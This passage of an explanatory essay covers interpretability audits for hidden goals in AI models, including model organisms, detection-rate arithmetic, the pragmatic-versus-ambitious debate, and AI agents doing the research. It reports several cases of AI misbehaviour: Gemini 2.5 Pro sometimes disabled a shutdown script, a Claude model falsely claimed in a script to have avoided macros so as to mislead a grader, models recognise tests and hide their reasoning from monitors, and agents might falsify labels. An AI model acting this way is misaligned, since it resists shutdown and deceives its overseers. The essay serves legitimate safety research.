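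Internal tools should have the greatest advantage when a model conceals its goal well. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt Marks and colleagues' model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it more thoroughly against attempts to extract its goal. The original model had learned to keep its goal secret only when speaking as the assistant, so having it write the user's next message revealed information about the goal in 1.2% of samples. Having it continue a description of an assistant that behaved strangely did so in 11.4%. These methods almost never worked on the new model.

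A sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model still had a feature that was active where the new model exploited a bias. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers did not know whether it would have led an auditor to the goal.

### What it means to find nothing

Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to make safeguards against deceptive AI highly reliable. The argument is that a deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. In May 2025 he rejected this argument in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He agrees that a model's behaviour can mislead, but thinks interpretability has equally serious problems, including superposition and the errors of its best tools.

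One of these problems is proving that a model isn't deceptive. Researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to be sure. One commenter suggested running only the 99.9% that researchers understand. Another replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered.

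The 12% rate can be used to work out how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. Suppose too that a method finds 12% of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm. If $p$ is the first number and $d$ the second, the chance of a hidden goal after the method finds nothing is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.88}{1 - 0.012} \approx 0.089$$

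If 100 of 1,000 such models have a hidden goal and the method finds 12 of them, the other 988 get a clean result, including 88 that have a hidden goal. A clean result therefore lowers the auditor's estimate that a model has a hidden goal only from 10% to 8.9%. A method that found 99% of hidden goals would lower it to about 0.1%.

A positive result can be much more informative. If the method also raised a false alarm on 1% of the 900 models without a hidden goal, it would flag nine of them along with 12 models that do have one, so a flagged model would have a 57% chance of having a hidden goal. If the false alarm rate were 5%, the chance would be 21%. A positive result also gives an auditor something specific to follow up, which a clean result does not. Anthropic's researchers, for example, followed up Opus 4.6's replies in Russian and found the faulty training examples behind them.

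### Whether imperfect methods add up

The usual reply is that several weak methods can be strong when combined. Nanda himself recommends this, and says interpretability can add "a valuable source of de-correlated signal" to tests of behaviour. If 20 audits each had an independent 12% chance of finding a hidden goal, all of them would miss it only 7.8% of the time. Twenty clean results would then lower the estimated probability of a hidden goal from 10% to about 0.9%.

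The calculation fails if the audits tend to miss the same goals. Suppose the method finds one kind of goal 60% of the time and never finds any other kind, and a fifth of hidden goals are of the first kind. The average detection rate is still 12%. After 20 clean audits, the auditor can practically rule out the first kind but not the others, so the estimated probability of a hidden goal falls only to 8.2%. Researchers cannot tell from an experiment on a single planted goal whether audits tend to miss the same goals.

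Using different methods should help more than repeating the same one, but the evidence suggests that they are only partly independent. In *AuditBench*, models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on example conversations, whichever type of tool the agent used. So a goal that is hard to find by prompting may also be hard to find by examining the model's internals. But the activation oracle found the behaviour about AI regulation in a group of models where conversation never revealed it.

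Prompting, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders also share a weakness, since they all rely on a model's ability to put things into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model might be unable to describe a hidden trigger for bad behaviour even though other internal methods can detect it. A linear probe might therefore add more to a set of prompting tests than an activation oracle would, even if the oracle scored better alone. To find out, researchers would need to publish which goals each method missed, as well as how many.

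### Planted goals and goals that arise in training

Success rates on planted goals are useful for judging real audits only if real hidden goals are about as easy to find. They may well be harder. The invented Oxford documents stated the biases that the model later exploited, and a goal that arose by accident might have no such source. Researchers also usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on that one subject, which can leave unusually clear traces.

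Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions, in models with about a billion weights. They used seven training methods for each quirk, adjusted so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they altered part of the data for one of the original training stages, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else.

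They then tried to detect the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. In most cases, the easiest version of a quirk was much easier to detect than the hardest. The realistic method often produced models that were harder to interpret, and models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. The models and quirks were simple, but the result casts doubt on any success rate measured on goals planted in only one way, including the 12%.

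Tests with planted goals could, in one way, make internal tools look worse than they are. A commenter on Nanda's essay points out that companies work much harder on how a commercial model comes across to users than researchers do on a test model. Prompting may therefore reveal less about a commercial model, and its activations would then be more informative by comparison.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026, includes an unplanned example. During training, the model had to write a script without macros, a kind of shorthand in code. It used one anyway and added a line to the script stating that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of the model's activations mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, though the model had written nothing about a grader or misleading one. The script itself showed the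 cheating, and the descriptions added a likely motive. An auditor looking for a goal that had not yet affected the model's behaviour would not have a clue like the script to show where to look.

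## Whether interpretability can keep pace with capability

Even if audits become reliable, that may happen too late for the models that most need them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described this problem in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) as a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how they worked.

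### The 2027 goal

Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that by 2030 to 2035 it would be a dependable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He compared it to an MRI scan, which a doctor uses to find a disease and then repeats to see whether the treatment is working.

His optimism came from recent results, including the traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku and the auditing game in which several teams found a planted goal. He also said much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate, Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most.

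If both forecasts were right, the powerful systems could arrive several years before the scanner. To narrow the gap, Amodei wanted more researchers to work on interpretability and governments to require companies to disclose how they use it to test models. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to understand their models. The FAS policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* warns that the gap will leave policymakers with difficult choices.

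Neel Nanda wrote *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* the following month, originally as a reply to this kind of argument. He later added a note that Amodei had not explicitly claimed that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception. In a podcast interview with Wiblin that summer, Nanda said he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI models are thinking. The field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds over the previous five years.

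### Two laboratories change their plans

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how a network works. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain the decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a test on current models that tracks progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first.

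When Anthropic ran its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers then steered the model away from recognising tests, using the difference between its activations on just two prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that attempts at near-complete understanding of models had contributed nothing to this result.

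In another case, the DeepMind team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model could disable the shutdown script, and it sometimes did so even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

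The team also made the change because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. The researchers had spent much of 2024 measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations, and had learned little about whether they were useful. They learned much more from practical tasks, on which the autoencoders often did worse than simpler methods. Their other reasons were that advanced AI may arrive soon and that current models are now capable enough to show the problems they want to study.

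The team continued to study model internals. They still consider autoencoders useful for finding things nobody expected, and they still value auditing games. They also acknowledge that the more ambitious goal might succeed with enough time and investment. Team members disagree about how much basic science the field should do.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of behaviour that has already occurred. The team still does some basic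 research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

The two teams had different reasons. DeepMind's researchers were partly disappointed with their methods, while Lindsey first cites growing demand. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to work out why. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

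Neither change necessarily abandons the 2027 goal, because reliably detecting most problems does not require understanding everything. Work on detecting hidden misbehaviour may be a more direct route to it. But by the end of 2026 the published audits fell well short of the goal. Automated auditors found one concealed goal in 12 to 15% of attempts, and the investigation that caught all three saboteurs involved models that had not learned to hide. It would also be hard to know when the 2027 goal had been met, because nobody knows how many problems a commercial model has, so nobody can calculate the share that audits find.

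### The argument over full understanding

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against mechanistic interpretability as a whole in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers in May 2025. They think large networks are more like the weather or a brain than like clockwork, because knowing the parts does not make the whole predictable. They also doubt that anyone can reduce a terabyte-sized model to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They note that more than a decade of research has produced little practical benefit, and they would prefer to study higher-level patterns of activation.

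The argument about size is a strong objection to understanding everything in a model, but a weaker one to understanding a single kind of decision. Researchers have to find out case by case whether something like a model's refusals can be described as briefly as "it adds", and the model's size does not settle the question. The decade without results is also a weaker objection than it seems, because Amodei dates the work on language models to 2021 and earlier research mostly concerned image networks.

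Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a few days after the DeepMind announcement. One of Gao's reasons is that two explanations of a model, such as that it is honest or that it is biding its time, can predict the same behaviour. Gao compares this to fixing software. Printing one value at a time is slow and can easily mislead a programmer, while a debugger that shows the whole state of the program can reveal mistaken assumptions at once.

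Gao's other reason is that developers who don't know why a safety method works cannot tell when it will stop working on future models. For example, subtracting one direction in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment changed the model's behaviour, but it is hard to say whether the 8% is how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real, or partly an effect of disturbing its activations. A method this simple might also fail on a model that represents tests differently, and the developers might get no warning.

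Others object to how pragmatic researchers judge success. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that interpretability tools take a lot of resources to build, yet researchers compare them with methods that take few resources and use only a model's text. It argues that the work that wins this comparison then survives, even if other work produced more understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post makes the related point that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful.

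The DeepMind team accepts that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. But they think researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so the next person to join the field would probably do more good on a practical problem. They also recognise that practical tests can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a test made of such cases, but it would miss any model that lies without writing that.

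The disagreement is largely about how soon dangerous systems will arrive. If they are two years away, a method that works for now is worth more than a theory that would take ten years to develop, but the theory is worth more if they are further off or very different from current models. Measurements of how fast models are improving are therefore direct evidence about which side is right.

### How fast models are improving

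METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. In November, it reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

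At this rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so the length of tasks models can do would grow 10 to 100 times over the one- or two-year lead Amodei hopes for. If the trend continued until April 2030, the earliest date in his bet, models would be able to do tasks that take a person about 36 years of full-time work. A projection that far ahead is unreliable, and these tasks are mostly in software, but it shows how much the scanner would have to improve just to work on the models that exist by then.

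A second measurement concerns how much of a model's thinking is visible in its chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best model tested earlier solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

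Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

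Unwritten reasoning makes interpretability both more useful and more difficult. The reasoning has to take place in the activations, where researchers can record it. But the calculation that researchers followed with the Jacobian lens in Claude Opus 4.6 had only three steps. A problem that takes a good student 40 minutes probably has many more, and researchers would have to find them all without any text to guide them.

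### What researchers could explain in 2023 and in 2026

Interpretability has no single measure like the time horizon, but the size of the systems that researchers have studied gives a rough comparison.

| Year | System | Size | What researchers could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Network for adding numbers | 512 neurons | Most of the algorithm, checked on all 12,769 questions |
| 2023 | One-layer language model | 512 neurons | Thousands of readable features |
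| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | not published | Some of the steps behind single answers, for about a quarter of prompts |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 1.64 million neurons | One main job for an estimated 90% of neuron poles |

The number of neurons studied grew from 512 to 1.64 million in three years, an impressive 3,200-fold increase. It doubled about every three months, slightly faster than METR's time horizons. The labels have improved too. When Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the neurons of their small language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could not think of any hypothesis about what it did. Cammarata now reports that models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, give results like those for Qwen3-32B.

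However, the kind of explanation changed as the networks grew. Researchers explained how the addition network's parts worked together on every possible input, whereas for Qwen3-32B they have described what individual parts respond to. By the 2023 standard, the largest network researchers have explained is not much bigger than the largest they had explained then.

If a model wrote 100,000 tokens during a 27-hour task, a person would need at least 50 years of full-time work to understand an attribution graph for each token. Even if an auditor skipped most of the graphs, the number left to read would grow as tasks got longer.

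### Handing the research to AI agents

The main reply to this problem is that AI agents can interpret the models. The progress that makes models harder to understand also makes agents better researchers, and interpretability suits them because the experiments run entirely on computers. Cammarata recommends running experiments on networks "at agentic scale" for this reason.

Agents already do a large share of AI research. According to an AISI letter to the British prime minister that Inc. Russia described, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing nearly six working days of agent work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

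The cost of labelling a network's neurons is the easiest to estimate. Patel and colleagues paid 3 to 61 cents to label a whole attribution graph. For a deliberately high estimate, suppose that labelling each neuron pole cost that much. Labelling all 3.28 million poles of Qwen3-32B would then cost between $98,000 and $2 million. Modern models have trillions of weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. A model with a trillion weights has about 31 times as many as Qwen3-32B. If it also had 31 times as many poles, labelling them all would cost between $3 million and $63 million.

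A large AI company could easily afford this, so the price of labels will not determine whether interpretability keeps pace with capability. Testing the labels costs more. If an agent spent $10 on interventions to check each pole, Qwen3-32B alone would cost $33 million.

Even accurate neuron labels don't describe attention or how neurons work together. Describing every pair of neurons in Qwen3-32B would cost about $40 billion at 3 cents per pair, so agents would need some way to choose which combinations to examine.

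Automated labels can also miss simpler things. In the output of Cammarata's tools, a neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs. The researchers looked more closely and found that one of these was detecting that "boat" was about to come next. The tools had missed this because they only used the text before each token.

Automation also speeds up research on making models more capable. If agents make all AI research five times as fast, interpretability is just as far behind as before. It catches up only if agents are better at it than at building more capable models, or if companies give it a larger share of their agents and computing power. The AISI letter mentions that AI systems still have trouble interpreting ambiguous results, which is a reason to doubt the first possibility. Work on improving a model often produces a clear score, but there is often no such score for deciding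 whether a neuron has one meaning or two.

### Who checks the agents

If agents produce more explanations than people can read, other AI systems will have to check them. The letter from AISI raises this problem for AI research in general and warns that errors missed at this stage could affect the next generation of models. In interpretability, the explanations are also supposed to be the evidence that a model can be trusted, but the agents doing the research may share that model's faults if they are copies of it or were trained in the same way.

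Checking the labels against each other would not be enough to validate them. Language models gave high scores to labels for features of networks with random weights. Claude Opus 4.7 was only modestly better than chance at ranking similar features by their effect on an answer.

Researchers can still check agents' work without repeating it. An explanation that predicts what will happen after an intervention is hard to find but easy to test, since anyone with the weights can run the intervention. A research group could also plant goals in some models and see whether the agents find them without being told which models have one. This would reveal agents that are careless or too eager to find something.

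Checking a random sample of labels would be less effective against an agent that deceives selectively. If a tenth of the 3.28 million labels for Qwen3-32B were wrong, a person who checked 1,000 of them at random could estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. But if an agent had deliberately falsified just ten labels, the chance of the sample including any of them would be only 0.3%. Having several unrelated models label the same neurons would make such errors harder to hide, provided that the models don't make the same mistakes.

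### Access from outside the companies

All these checks require the model's weights. Outside researchers have repeated several of the experiments on open models, but they cannot do the same for Claude or GPT models. When Anthropic reports that a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a test, nobody outside the company can rerun the experiment without its permission.

According to the AISI letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Developers decide how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they stay within that limit. The institute planned to propose voluntary standards for monitoring and for openness about automated research within weeks.

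Companies began to give a few outsiders more access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors who work inside the company. They are METR, Goodfire (where Cammarata works), and the AI research organisations Apollo Research and Transluce.

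OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The scope matters for interpretability because assessors who can read only transcripts and internal reports can judge whether a company's claims are consistent, but they would need to run new interventions on the weights to find out whether an explanation of the model is true.
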